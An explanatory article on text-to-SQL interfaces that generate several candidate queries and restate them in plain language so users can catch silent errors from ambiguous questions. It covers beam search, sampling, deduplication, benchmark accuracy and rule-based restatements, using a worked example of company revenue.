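# Showing users several candidate database queries before one is run

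## How can a machine-generated database query be wrong without anyone noticing?

A relational database stores data in tables. Each row describes one thing, such as an order, and each column holds one kind of fact about it, such as the date or the amount. To get an answer from the tables, someone has to write a query, which is a formal instruction that specifies which tables to read, which rows to keep and what to calculate. The usual language is SQL, which descends from Chamberlin and Boyce's *SEQUEL* (1974), a query language made of fixed templates with English keywords. The database author Chris Date explains in Redgate's *Chris Date and the Relational Model* that the name was later changed for legal reasons.

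Text-to-SQL systems are for the many people who need figures from a database but never learn SQL. The system takes a question in ordinary language, looks up the table and column names, and writes the query, now usually with a large language model.

People who cannot write SQL usually cannot read it either, so they will struggle to check the result. Some mistakes are still obvious. If the query names a column that does not exist, the database returns an error message instead of an answer. A silent error occurs when a query runs normally and returns a believable number, but answers a different question from the one the user asked. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, call such failures deceptive because the returned data often look plausible enough for the user to accept and act on.

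One way to catch a silent error is to involve the user before the query runs. Baik, in *Fragment-Driven Natural Language Interaction with Databases* (2020), describes a loop that several systems share:

1. The user asks a question in ordinary language.
2. The system generates candidate queries, that is, several SQL queries that might each answer the question.
3. The user picks one candidate, or rejects them all (the None option) and rephrases the question.
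4. The system runs the chosen query and returns the answer.

Many systems run the query they rank first and show only its result, without offering the user a choice. Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2026) describe this as typical in *PLEASQLARIFY*. Baik criticises systems that do offer a choice but present it in SQL, because people who use the system because they don't know SQL then have to choose between pieces of SQL. The remedy is a restatement, a plain-language description of what each candidate query does, which the user can compare with what they meant.

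### One question, four revenues

Suppose a small company keeps its orders in a table called `orders`:

| Order | order_date | ship_date | amount | status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2025-03-04 | 2025-03-06 | 100 | paid |
| 2 | 2025-07-10 | 2025-07-12 | 50 | refunded |
| 3 | 2025-12-30 | 2026-01-02 | 200 | paid |
| 4 | 2024-12-29 | 2025-01-03 | 80 | paid |

A manager asks, "What was our revenue in 2025?" The table holds everything the system needs for an answer. But every order has two dates, and for orders 3 and 4 the two dates lie on different sides of New Year. Order 2 brought in 50 that the company later paid back. The question therefore contains two ambiguity points, phrases that can map to the database in more than one reasonable way. "In 2025" can refer to the order date or to the ship date, and "revenue" can include refunded orders or leave them out. Two options at each point make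 four readings:

| Reading | Date that counts | Refunded orders | Orders added up | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | order date | counted | 1, 2, 3 | 350 |
| B | order date | left out | 1, 3 | 300 |
| C | ship date | counted | 1, 2, 4 | 230 |
| D | ship date | left out | 1, 4 | 180 |

In SQL, reading A looks like this:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM orders
WHERE order_date >= '2025-01-01'
  AND order_date <  '2026-01-01';
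```

And this is reading D:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM orders
WHERE ship_date >= '2025-01-01'
  AND ship_date <  '2026-01-01'
  AND status <> 'refunded';
```

The first line adds up the amounts, `FROM` names the table, and the conditions after `WHERE` select which rows to include. `<>` means "is not equal to". Both queries are valid SQL and run without errors. If the manager meant reading D and the system runs the query for reading A, the screen shows 350 instead of 180, and nothing on it suggests a problem.

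Ordinary questions can be ambiguous. Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARCS*, point out that the answer to "What was the total sales revenue?" depends on how one treats refunded, cancelled and partly returned orders, and that a company may base its annual budget on the figure. Another of their examples is the number of GitHub issues opened in 2025, which may or may not include issues that were closed and then reopened that year.

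Whether a phrase is ambiguous depends on the database as much as on the English. "New York" can mean a city or a state, but Hu and colleagues note that it has only one possible meaning in a database that has a column for cities and none for states. Conversely, a phrase that is precise in English becomes ambiguous when several columns hold nearly the same information. The `orders` table has two date columns, which doubles the number of ways to read the manager's question. The manager may never have seen the table and has no way of knowing this.

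### Ambiguity and mistranslation

The two sources of silent error are ambiguity and mistranslation, in which the query fits no reasonable reading of the question. Suppose a user asks for revenue in 2025, but the system omits the year and adds up every amount in the table, returning 430. That query is wrong whichever date the user meant and whether or not they wanted refunds subtracted.

To the user, 350 and 430 look equally plausible, but their causes and remedies differ. In a mistranslation, the question contained the necessary information and the system mishandled it, so a better system would make the mistake less often. An ambiguous question lacks that information. A better model can guess which reading is likelier or look for a company rule that decides it, but without such a rule only the user knows which revenue they wanted. A list of restated candidates can in principle help with both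 problems, because the user can choose between readings A to D and can also reject a candidate whose restatement mentions no year.

A sentence can be ambiguous in several ways without its writer noticing. In *Constructing Expressive Relational Queries with Dual-Specification Synthesis* (2020), Baik, Jin and colleagues imagine a user called Kevin who asks a film database for movies starring actors "from before 1995, and those after 2000". The years may be when the films were released or when the actors were born. "Actors" may mean only men or performers of any gender. If it means only men, that restriction may apply to all the films or just the early ones. Baik, Jin and colleagues consider the request hard to decipher even for a human SQL expert. Kevin wants films from before 1995 with male actors, plus all films from after 2000, but the system in their scenario ranks that query fifteenth,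 too far down for him to see it. The usefulness of a candidate list is therefore limited by its coverage, the share of questions for which the correct query is among the candidates shown.

Hu and colleagues measured the two sources of error separately. Their benchmark, also called ARCS, contains 101 ambiguous questions about six existing databases, with every valid reading of each question written out alongside its SQL. In one test, a model had to find the ambiguities itself and present the options to a simulated user, a language model that knew the intended reading. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol got the right result in 51.77% of cases. In another test, the model was told the intended reading from the start, and its score rose to 74.60%. The difference of about 23 percentage points is roughly how much ambiguity lowered the score, even when the model could ask a user questions. In the remaining quarter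 of cases, the model failed to write the right SQL even though it had been told the intended reading.

The older gpt-5, at its default setting, scored higher than gpt-6-sol on the whole task (57.88%) but lower when given the intended reading (67.52%). Evidently, a model that is better at writing SQL is not always better at noticing ambiguity. When Hu and colleagues sorted the failures of three representative models, the two most common kinds were silent errors: queries that ran but matched no valid reading, and queries that ran but matched a reading the user had not intended. Because ARCS consists entirely of ambiguous questions, its scores don't show how often a system fails in ordinary use.

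### The right answer from the wrong query

A wrong query can return the right answer, so even a user who already knows roughly what the answer should be cannot always catch the error by looking at the result. *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (Berant, Deutch and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a table of Olympic Games with columns for year, country and city, and the question "Greece held its last Olympics in what year?" The system answers 2004, which is correct. The right query takes all the rows where the country is Greece and returns the largest year. But the system may have run another candidate that also returns 2004, such as a query for the year in the row just above Beijing, because Athens comes directly before Beijing in the table.

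The difference between the two queries doesn't matter to someone who needs the year only once, but it matters to people who save the query and rerun it as the data change. If Greece hosts another Olympics, the query for the largest year will return the new date, while the query for the row above Beijing will still return 2004. Berant and colleagues have in mind users who want a figure every day, such as the average price of the top five stocks on Wall Street.

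The same thing can happen in the table of orders. Take a query meant for reading B, by order date and without refunds, in which the system has left out the end of the year:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM orders
WHERE order_date >= '2025-01-01'
  AND status <> 'refunded';
```

On the four rows above, the query returns 300, the figure for reading B, because the table contains no orders placed in 2026. Then a customer places and pays for an order of 90 in January 2026, and the same query now returns 390 as the revenue for 2025. Anyone who checked it in December would have found it correct. A good restatement would have exposed the fault even then, provided the reader noticed that it described orders placed "on or after 1 January 2025" with no end date.

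### How accurate are the systems now?

Researchers usually score text-to-SQL systems by execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the generated query returns the same result as a reference query. By this kind of measure, the systems have improved quickly. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* is a demanding benchmark built from business databases that often have more than 1,000 columns, and its solutions can exceed 100 lines of SQL. On the 547-question version called Spider 2.0-Snow, the lab's own agent scored 12.98% with GPT-4o and 23.58% with o1-preview, both models from 2024. Hu and colleagues put the best results in 2026 at above 80%. The lab's leaderboard lists 84.10% for a system from ByteDance, 86.28% for one from AT&T and RelationalAI, and 90.31% for the leader, Native mini, which still misses about 53 of the questions.

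Alrashed and colleagues describe two ways execution accuracy can mislead. A wrong query can return the same result as the reference query by coincidence, especially when the database holds few rows, and so be scored as correct. The reference query can also be wrong, in which case a system that writes the correct query is marked wrong. When they examined failures on three older benchmarks, they found that more than two-thirds were faults in the benchmark.

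*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) audited the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions whose reference SQL was public and found errors in 62.8% of them. For BIRD Mini-Dev, a sample from another widely used benchmark, the figure was 52.8%. Some of these errors are ambiguous questions for which the benchmark accepts only one reading. Others are silent errors made by human annotators. One query for the weather within 5 km of a given point swaps the latitude and longitude, so it searches around a different place. Another, written for a question about pupils in grades 1 through 12, uses a count that includes kindergarten. People who knew SQL wrote these queries as model answers, and the benchmarks' own checks did not catch the errors.

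Faulty reference queries can have a large effect on scores. Jin and Zhu corrected 100 examples from BIRD and retested 16 systems. One of them, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first, while others dropped. The Spider 2.0 team revised its reference queries in October 2025, after Jin and Zhu's audit, so their 62.8% figure may no longer hold. But if even a fifth of the references are still faulty, a system that scores 90% must match some of the faulty ones. So although the leaderboard is good evidence of fast progress, a 90% score is rather weak evidence that 90% of the answers are correct.

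A high benchmark score is weak evidence that a system handles ambiguous questions well. According to Hu and colleagues, most of the popular benchmarks consist of long questions that spell everything out, often more fully than a real user would. A high score on such questions shows mainly that mistranslation has become rarer. To show how people ask when nobody has edited their questions, Chan and colleagues point to CoSQL, a collection of conversations in which users asked SQL experts for fairly basic queries. Of its 2,459 conversations, 31.9% (about 784) contained a request whose meaning needed clarification. The share of single questions that are ambiguous is presumably lower, since a conversation can contain several requests. The experts could ask users what they meant, but a system that simply runs its top query has to guess.

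### Restating the query, from 1974 onwards

Asking the user to confirm is as old as SQL. *Codd's Dream*, by jpmonteiro, describes two 1974 papers that aimed to open databases to people without computer training. The SEQUEL paper offered a simpler formal language to those willing to learn one. "Seven Steps to Rendezvous with the Casual User" was by E. F. Codd, the inventor of the relational model, who wanted people to ask in their own language. Codd assumed that the machine would sometimes misunderstand. His system, Rendezvous, held a dialogue with the user to clarify the question and, according to *Problems in Natural-Language Interface to DSMS with Examples from EUFID* (Templeton and Burger, 1983), sent nothing to the database until the user was satisfied with its interpretation. IBM later built an experimental version, described in *RENDEZVOUS Version 1* (Codd, Arnold and colleagues, 1978).

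Shneiderman described the problem of silent errors early on, in *Improving the Human Factors Aspect of Database Interactions* (1978). A query with correct syntax will produce something reasonable, so "how are users to know that there is a bug?" Shneiderman also ran a small experiment in which people who wrote their questions in English asked significantly more questions that the database could not answer than people who used a formal query language. If the manager asked for profit, every candidate query would be wrong because the table of orders has no column for costs, and the None option would be the only correct choice.

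Thompson, Ross and colleagues wrote in *Building Usable Menu-Based Natural Language Interfaces To Databases* (1983) that users had some trouble comparing a restatement of their question with their original wording, and often had difficulty choosing the one they wanted from several paraphrases. They gave no figures for this observation. In their own system at Texas Instruments, users built each question from menus of words and phrases, so the system could process every finished question. Some questions were still ambiguous. For example, a user might look for courses that are prerequisites of courses in computer science "and whose course credits is 3", where the three credits could belong to either the prerequisite or the computer science course. The system then displayed both interpretations in a menu. It kept the user's own words and marked the difference with numbers and indentation, so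 the user didn't have to read a paraphrase.

Others kept working on the paraphrase itself. Lowden and De Roeck (1986), in *The REMIT System for Paraphrasing Relational Query Expressions*, required it to state in clear, unambiguous and grammatical English how the system had understood the question. *A STEP Towards Realizing Codd's Vision of Rendezvous with the Casual User* (2007) presents a system in which an administrator pairs phrases with small pieces of formal query, producing a grammar that translates English into queries and queries into English. Berant and colleagues' software takes the candidate queries from a parser trained by machine learning, describes each one in a sentence, highlights the table cells it uses, and lets the user choose among them.

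## How does a system produce alternatives worth showing?

A language model writes a query one token at a time, where a token is a word, a symbol or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of the whole query is the product of the probabilities of the tokens chosen. A system that always takes the most likely token produces only one query. To offer the user a choice, it has to keep less likely continuations as well or generate more queries some other way.

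### Beam search

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial queries, say three, as it generates. At each step, the system extends each unfinished query with every possible next token, keeps the three most probable results and discards the rest. When all three are finished, they become the candidate queries, ranked by probability.

Take the manager's question about revenue in 2025, with invented numbers. Suppose the model gives `order_date` a probability of 0.9 and `ship_date` 0.1. After the date conditions, it can end the query with a semicolon (0.5), end it without one (0.3), or add the condition that leaves out refunds (0.2). That makes six possible queries:

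| Rank | Date column | Ending | Reading | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `order_date` | semicolon | A | 0.45 |
| 2 | `order_date` | no semicolon | A | 0.27 |
| 3 | `order_date` | refunds left out | B | 0.18 |
| 4 | `ship_date` | semicolon | C | 0.05 |
| 5 | `ship_date` | no semicolon | C | 0.03 |
| 6 | `ship_date` | refunds left out | D | 0.02 |

A beam search that keeps three queries returns two versions of reading A and one of reading B. The two versions differ only by a semicolon, which doesn't change what the query does, so the duplicate takes a place that could have gone to reading C. A manager who meant reading D would need a list of six queries to find it.

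Ordinary beam search often produces queries that differ only in a trailing semicolon or in the order in which they join tables, according to *Semantic-aware Decoding for Diverse Text-to-SQL under Schema Ambiguity* (2026). In *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity*, Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues (2023) tested several models on AmbiQT, a benchmark they built by altering databases so that each question has two valid queries. Only a small percentage of the models' top-five lists contained both. They read through the output of two of the models and found that beam search tended to make minor changes to its best guess.

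### How much a longer list adds

*Turing* (2021) describes a system that generates candidate queries with a beam of five and lets the user compare them. Averaged over five training runs, the top query was right 73.8% of the time, the best three contained a right query 77.3% of the time, and the best five did 78.3% of the time. The second and third candidates together therefore added 3.5 percentage points, and the fourth and fifth together added one. The paper's headline figures are 75.1% for the top query and 78.3% for the best five, but they aren't quite comparable because the 75.1% comes from the best of the five runs.

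The five candidates included a correct query for 78.3% of the questions. This is the system's coverage, and a user choosing from the list can't do better. The top query was wrong for 26.2% of the questions, and the other four candidates included a correct one in only about a sixth of those cases, or 4.5% of all questions. For the remaining 21.7%, the best a user can do is choose the None option.

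Users who sometimes choose badly end up with the right query less often than coverage allows. If coverage is *c* and users pick the right query with probability *p* when it is on the list, they get the right query for a share *c* × *p* of the questions. To beat Turing's top query, *p* has to exceed 73.8 / 78.3, or about 94%. A less reliable user gets fewer right answers than one who always accepts the top query, although rejecting a list of wrong queries still helps because it prevents a silent error.

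Turing's gain is small partly because it was measured on Spider, an older benchmark that accepts one reading of each question and whose questions are mostly unambiguous. If a question has two equally likely readings, the top query can be right only about half the time, and a list with both readings would double that. A list therefore helps more with ambiguous questions, provided its candidates differ in meaning.

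### Sampling repeatedly and running several models

A system can run the model several times, picking each token at random in proportion to its probability instead of keeping the most likely continuations. In the invented example, where `ship_date` has a probability of 0.1, the chance of getting at least one query that uses the ship date is 41% in five runs (1 − 0.9⁵) and 65% in ten. If the probability were only 0.01, the chance in ten runs would be 10%.

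Language models often seem to be this lopsided. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) sampled a small model, Qwen3 4B, five and ten times per question on Ambrosia, their earlier benchmark of ambiguous questions. One example is "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. Sampling did no better than a single answer, because the model kept giving the same reading. They conclude that a model's probabilities don't reliably reflect the ambiguity of a question. They ran this test on only one small model, but Bhaskar and colleagues also found that sampling methods designed to make ordinary prose more varied did little for SQL.

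Different models may have different habits, so another option is to give the same question to several of them. Mazumder, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *AtomSQL*, show what three models made of "Show two older students who have two pets":

- T5-LM returned the ID of every student with exactly two pets and ignored age.
- Llama 3 took "older" to mean above the average age. It also counted pets by surname, so two students called Smith with one pet each would count as a Smith with two pets.
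- SQLCoder took "two pets" to mean at least two, and returned the two oldest students who qualified.

All three queries run without errors. Some of the differences come from ambiguities, such as whether "two" means exactly two, while others are mistakes, like the surnames. Disagreement between models shows where to look for a problem, but not that each version is a reasonable reading.

Mazumder and colleagues also use agreement to score the candidates. AtomSQL splits each query into small parts, such as a condition or a join, and gives each part a confidence score based on how many models produced it. These scores can show which part is doubtful, which a single probability for the whole query can't. Still, the models can all miss the same interpretation of a question, so they may agree completely on the order date when the user meant the ship date.

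### Writing out the meanings first

The methods so far look for variety in the SQL. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Disambiguate First Parse Later*, look for it in English. Their system works in three steps:

1. A language model lists the possible meanings of the question. For "return the rating of each hotel", these might be the number of stars, the guests' scores, or both.
2. A second model, which they trained for the purpose, reads the question and the list and adds any meanings that are missing. If nothing is missing, it outputs "All interpretations are covered."
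3. A third model translates each meaning into SQL.

The second step exists because language models tend to list only their preferred readings. To train the second model, Saparina and Lapata turned the listed readings into SQL, ran it, and compared the results with those of the reference queries. If a reference query's result was missing, they knew the first model had left out that reading.

They measured how often the final list held at least one valid reading, and how often it held all of them:

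| Method | AmbiQT: at least one | AmbiQT: all | Ambrosia: at least one | Ambrosia: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly for several queries | 62.3% | 12.3% | 29.4% | 0.9% |
| List meanings, then translate | 81.8% | 26.0% | 81.9% | 16.9% |
| List meanings, add missing ones, translate | 92.3% | 53.2% | 84.4% | 18.8% |

Some of the increase from the first row to the second comes from the translation step, which used a model four times as large as the first row's. Comparing the last two rows is a fairer test of adding missing meanings. The difference was large on AmbiQT, the benchmark that supplied the training data, and small on Ambrosia. Even when Saparina and Lapata gave the translation step Ambrosia's human-written readings, it got all of them right for only 49% of the questions.

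Saparina and Lapata's later system, IntentRL, uses a single small model that writes up to five readings in one response, each followed by its SQL, and can take the earlier readings into account as it writes the next. Training rewarded it for finding more of the valid readings when a question was ambiguous and for avoiding extra ones when it was not. They report that IntentRL found every reading of Ambrosia's ambiguous questions 74.1% of the time. Two larger models that had the same instructions but no special training did so far less often: Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14.5% of cases and GPT-5.4, set to high effort, in 16.0%.

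Coverage requires only that the list include the reading the user meant, so finding every valid reading is a stricter test. The average share of valid readings found is closer to coverage, because it equals the chance that the user's reading is on the list if each reading is equally likely to be the intended one. IntentRL scored 82.4% on this measure and GPT-5.4 scored 50.3%.

In *Probing Ambiguity*, Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026) got more variety without training a model. In their system, AIR, one agent states the most likely reading, and a second agent has to find a different one. The second agent then repeats the search with all the earlier readings ruled out, until it finds nothing new or the list reaches five. Each reading comes with the agent's own confidence score, and the system drops alternatives that score below a threshold.

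When the models had access to the whole database, IntentRL found every valid result for 82.3% of Ambrosia's questions, including the unambiguous ones, compared with 75.8% for AIR. When they had only the table and column names, as may happen in a company that won't send its data to an outside model, AIR did better, with 70.1% to IntentRL's 66.4%. AIR also returned much shorter lists, averaging 1.76 candidates. IntentRL always generated five in these tests, and they gave only 2.99 different results on average. However, AIR is slow, taking about 40 seconds per question in an unoptimised version.

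### Removing duplicates

The simplest way to find duplicates is to compare the text of the queries after standardising spaces, capitals and semicolons. This would remove the second and fifth queries in the beam search table. It would miss duplicates that join the same tables in a different order.

A system can also remove duplicate candidates by comparing their results. It runs every candidate on the current data and keeps one query for each distinct result. It has to do this before the user has approved anything, which is safe for queries that only read data but can be slow on a large database. Both AIR and the three-step system of Saparina and Lapata can filter their candidates this way. Yin and colleagues argue that if two readings return the same result, the ambiguity doesn't affect the answer, so there is no reason to ask the user about it.

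As with the query about the Olympics, that holds only until the data change. Suppose the manager asks for 2025 revenue at the end of June, when the table holds only orders 1 and 4:

| Reading | Revenue at the end of June | Revenue after order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A (order date, refunds counted) | 100 | 150 |
| B (order date, refunds left out) | 100 | 100 |
| C (ship date, refunds counted) | 180 | 230 |
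| D (ship date, refunds left out) | 180 | 180 |

In June nobody has had a refund, so the system treats A and B as duplicates, and likewise C and D. It shows the manager only A and C. The manager, who wants refunds left out, picks A and saves it for the monthly report. In July a customer places order 2 and gets a refund, and from then on the report is wrong by 50. The manager's check could not prevent this error because the system had already removed the right query from the list.

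In *AskWise*, Liang, Mei and Fan (2026) tested whether queries that return the same result still agree after a small change to the data. They took 1,206 pairs of reference queries from AmbiQT that returned the same result, swapped two values in one column and ran the queries again. The results now differed for 424 pairs (35%). The pairs come from the part of AmbiQT where the ambiguity lies between two columns with similar names, and the researchers chose the swap to test that weakness, so the 35% can't be applied to all apparent duplicates. They say that estimating the real frequency would require data on how people correct their records.

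They then asked two models, Doubao Lite and GPT Sol, for up to four queries on each of 155 questions. Comparing results on both the original and the altered data before removing duplicates saved 27 valid readings for Doubao Lite and 31 for GPT Sol. But of the 208 valid readings sought, Doubao Lite never generated 67 and GPT Sol never generated 62, about twice as many as careless removal of duplicates would have lost.

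The strictest method is to prove that two queries are equivalent, meaning they return the same result on every possible database. No program can settle this for all pairs of SQL queries. Liang and colleagues list tools that handle part of the problem. Cosette proves equivalence or finds a counterexample for some kinds of SQL, and VeriEQL checks equivalence on all databases up to a limited size.

Whether two queries are equivalent can depend on what the database allows. One query might ask for orders before 1 January 2026 and another for orders up to and including 31 December 2025. They are equivalent if the column stores only dates. If it also stores times, the second query may leave out orders placed after 00:00 on 31 December. VeriEQL can therefore take the database's rules into account.

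Comparing results doesn't filter out all near-copies. If one query returns a salary range and another returns the same range with the job title beside it, the results differ even though both answer the question. When Liang and colleagues had an AI model examine 100 generated queries that matched no reference, the output columns differed in 46 of them. A system that treats every such difference as a new interpretation of the question will fill its list with choices that hardly matter to the user.

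### Finding every reading and nothing else

A good list contains all the reasonable readings of a question and no others, and the ARCS benchmark measures both. Hu and colleagues built it by having gpt-4.1 generate 180 questions for each of its six databases, whose contents they left unchanged, and then selecting the questions that were realistic and ambiguous. Each question took about two and a half hours to annotate with its readings and SQL.

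One of the questions closely resembles the manager's: "Report the total revenue for each nation in 1995." Revenue can be counted before or after discounts, and with or without returned items. The nation can be the customer's or the supplier's. The year can refer to any of four dates, from the order to the receipt of the goods. These choices give 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 valid queries.

The 101 finished questions have 413 queries in total. Hu and colleagues turned the questions into 311 tasks by reusing them, each time with a different intended reading. The figure of 331 in one passage of their paper is a mistake, because the released dataset has 311 tasks and the percentages work only with that number.

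The table shows how often a model found every ambiguity point and reading, how often it found exactly those with nothing added, and how often it ended up with the right result after putting its options to a simulated user:

| Model | Found all | Found exactly those | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 (high effort) | 61.09% | 0.00% | 57.56% |
| gpt-6-sol | 40.84% | 9.32% | 51.77% |
| gpt-6-luna | 31.19% | 10.61% | 46.30% |
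| gemini-3-pro | 26.37% | 13.83% | 44.05% |
| claude-opus-4.5 | 22.51% | 8.04% | 38.59% |
| gptoss-120b | 16.72% | 1.61% | 26.05% |

At high effort, gpt-5 found everything the annotators had listed in 190 of the 311 tasks, but in all 190 it also added at least one point or reading they had not listed. The newer gpt-6-sol found everything in 127 tasks and added nothing in 29 of those. In this table, the models that found more also got more right results, so the extra options did less harm than missing ones. But the user was simulated and couldn't get tired of reading long lists. For a person choosing between whole queries, one unnecessary point with two options doubles the length of the list.

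According to Hu and colleagues, a model may produce the extra readings because it treats a clear phrase as ambiguous or fails to check the database. One model left "year" open to any value, although the tables covered only 2022 and 2023. A model may also offer the same meaning twice, for example by listing "Q4 of 1996 and full year 1997" separately from the continuous period between the same dates.

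Whether some of the extra readings are wrong may be a matter of opinion. The annotators left out readings they considered unrealistic, and in their second round they found mistakes in more than 60% of their own questions, including missed ambiguity points and readings. A score for finding exactly the right set is bound to be harsh when even experts with hours to spend on each question need several attempts.

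More computing effort helps up to a point. At minimal effort, gpt-5 got the right result in 37.62% of tasks, about 20 percentage points below its score at the default setting, but high effort did not improve on the default. Telling o4-mini which kinds of ambiguity to look for raised its score from 52.25% to 80.00% on Ambrosia, but only from 42.44% to 46.30% on ARCS. Ambrosia has three kinds of ambiguity and small artificial databases, so IntentRL's high score there may not carry over to a company's own data.

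Hu and colleagues also looked at which ambiguities three of the models overlooked. All three did poorly when the question left open how to calculate a figure, such as whether revenue in the manager's question includes refunded orders.

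## How is a query restated in plain language, and can the restatement be trusted?

A list that contains the right query is only useful if the user can recognise it. There are two main ways to describe a candidate query in plain language: a program can translate it piece by piece with fixed rules, or a language model can read it and describe it freely. Reading B of the manager's question, which goes by the order date and leaves out refunds, will serve as the example:

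```sql
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM orders
WHERE order_date >= '2025-01-01'
  AND order_date <  '2026-01-01'
  AND status <> 'refunded';
```

### Translating with fixed rules

A query language has a grammar, a set of rules for building queries out of smaller parts. A rule-based system attaches an English phrase to each grammar rule and joins the phrases in the same way that the query joins its parts. Berant and colleagues do this for a query language that works on one table at a time. In their table of Olympic Games, one rule produces "value in column Year where column Country is Greece", and the rule for taking the largest value puts "maximum of" in front. In the same style, reading B would come out roughly like this:

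> the sum of values in column amount in rows where value of column order_date is at least 2025-01-01 and also less than 2026-01-01 and where value of column status is not refunded

Berant and colleagues admit that the syntax of their restatements is somewhat clumsy, but they keep the references to rows and columns because these help non-experts see what the query does.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, present a system called STEPS that breaks the long sentence into numbered steps. It works as follows:

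1. STEPS splits the query into clauses, such as the `WHERE` clause with all its conditions.
2. It replaces each keyword and symbol with a fixed phrase. `FROM` becomes "In table", `WHERE` becomes "Keep the records where", and `SUM` becomes "the sum value of".
3. It puts the clauses in the order in which the database carries them out. SQL starts with `SELECT`, but the database has to find the rows before it can add anything up.

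Applied to reading B, the rules give:

1. In table orders.
2. Keep the records where the order date is greater than or equal to 2025-01-01 and the order date is less than 2026-01-01 and the status is not refunded.
3. Return the sum value of the amount.

The readable name "order date" comes from a list that someone has to write once for each database. Without the list, STEPS uses the column's own name, `order_date`.

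The user can also correct a step by editing its text. If the manager meant the ship date, they can replace "order date" with "ship date" in step 2. STEPS makes simple changes like this directly in the SQL, without a language model. For more complicated edits, it uses a trained model that rewrites only the affected clause. In tests, this model produced exactly the right clause 90.6% of the time. In one failure, it applied a condition to individual rows instead of to the total cost of each category.

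The main advantage of fixed rules is that the text depends only on the query. If the system adds a condition to the query, the condition appears in the text, even if the user didn't ask for it. The main drawback is length. *SQLucid* (Tian, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants to know which airport has the most flights to the most popular destination. The restatement takes ten steps, five to find the destination and five to find the airport.

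Rules also work only for the parts of SQL that someone has written them for. STEPS covers the keywords in the Spider benchmark. SQLsynth, the system in *Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation* (2025), reuses the STEPS rules and uses a language model for queries they don't cover, giving it examples of the rule-based text to imitate.

### Showing the data behind the words

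Reading seven long sentences, one for each candidate, takes time. To speed this up, Berant and colleagues also mark the table cells that each query uses. They sort the cells into three sets, each of which contains the one before:

- **Output cells** hold the values that the query returns or uses to calculate its answer. The system colours them.
- **Examined cells** also include the cells that met a condition along the way. The system puts a frame around them.
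- **Column cells** include every cell in the columns that the query uses. The system lights them up faintly.

For reading B, with the date range treated as a single condition, the manager would see this:

| Order | order_date | ship_date | SUM(amount) | status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2025-03-04 (framed) | 2025-03-06 | 100 (coloured) | paid (framed) |
| 2 | 2025-07-10 (framed) | 2025-07-12 | 50 (lit) | refunded (lit) |
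| 3 | 2025-12-30 (framed) | 2026-01-02 | 200 (coloured) | paid (framed) |
| 4 | 2024-12-29 (lit) | 2025-01-03 | 80 (lit) | paid (framed) |

The `ship_date` column has no marks, so the manager can tell at a glance that the query ignores it. For reading D, `order_date` would be unmarked instead, and for reading A, which counts refunds, `status` would have no marks either.

Berant and colleagues tested the highlights on 20 online workers, who each answered 20 questions. The ten who saw both highlights and sentences took 16.2 minutes on average, while the ten who saw only sentences took 24.7. The two groups were equally accurate. The medians were closer, at 16.6 and 20.7 minutes, which suggests that a few slow readers account for part of the difference in averages.

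Highlights can't replace the text, because different queries can mark the same cells. In an example from Berant and colleagues, "more than 4" games and "at least 5 and also less than 17" games pick out the same players in a table of footballers. Likewise, reading B would have the same highlights without its end date.

For large tables, the user sees only a few rows, one from each set where possible. In the table of orders, either order 2 or order 4 could represent the rows that the query examined but did not include in the sum. If the system picked order 4, the manager would not see the refunded order.

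SQLucid, which builds on STEPS, connects the text to the data in two other ways. When the user hovers over a column name in the text, the system opens the right table and highlights that column. When the user clicks on a step, the system runs the query through that step and shows the result. For reading B, step 1 would show all four orders, step 2 would show orders 1 and 3, and step 3 would show 300.

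Tian and colleagues added these features after three people tried STEPS and had trouble finding the columns in the text and understanding joins, which combine rows from two tables. In an imagined example, the user asks about the first quarter of 2022 and finds "Keep the records where month is January" among the steps. The system has misread the quarter as January and left out the year. The user can see the first mistake from the text alone, but has to notice that the year is missing to catch the second.

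For large databases, *DIY*, by Narechania, Fourney and colleagues, runs the query on a small sample of relevant rows, so that the user can work out the answer by hand and compare. The four orders would make a good sample for reading B, because the manager can easily add 100 and 200. SQLucid runs its steps on the full database instead. Tian and colleagues say that samples confused users when the result didn't match the one from the full data. With the full database, the user can inspect the real rows but can't follow the calculation by hand when there are 50,000 orders to add up.

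DIY also shows which words of the question correspond to which parts of the query. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, similarly recommends a note beside each clause quoting the phrase it came from, such as "in 2023" for `year = 2023`. These links can reveal an omission. If the query leaves out the year, "in 2025" has no link. They are less useful when the system has picked the wrong column, because a link from "in 2025" to `order_date` looks just as natural as one to `ship_date`. And they can't reveal the missing condition on refunds, because the manager's question doesn't mention refunds.

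### Drawing the query

Some queries are hard to put into words. *QueryVis* (Leventidis, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2020) turns SQL into diagrams instead. Each table is a box that lists the relevant columns, and lines connect the columns that the query compares. A dashed frame around a box means "there is no such row", and a double frame means "for all such rows". Arrows show the reading order.

The diagrams are most useful for queries with nested conditions. One example from Leventidis and colleagues finds people who go to some bar that serves only drinks they like. SQL has no direct way to express "only", so the query has to look for a bar that serves no drink the person does not like. Compared with a query for bars that serve *some* drink the person likes, the SQL has 167% more words, while the diagram has only 7% more visual elements. Leventidis and colleagues also proved that each valid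 diagram for queries with up to three levels of nesting corresponds to only one logical structure.

However, QueryVis can't draw reading B because it has no symbol for a sum, though it could show the `orders` table with the three conditions. It also leaves out conditions joined by `OR` and the special rules for empty cells.

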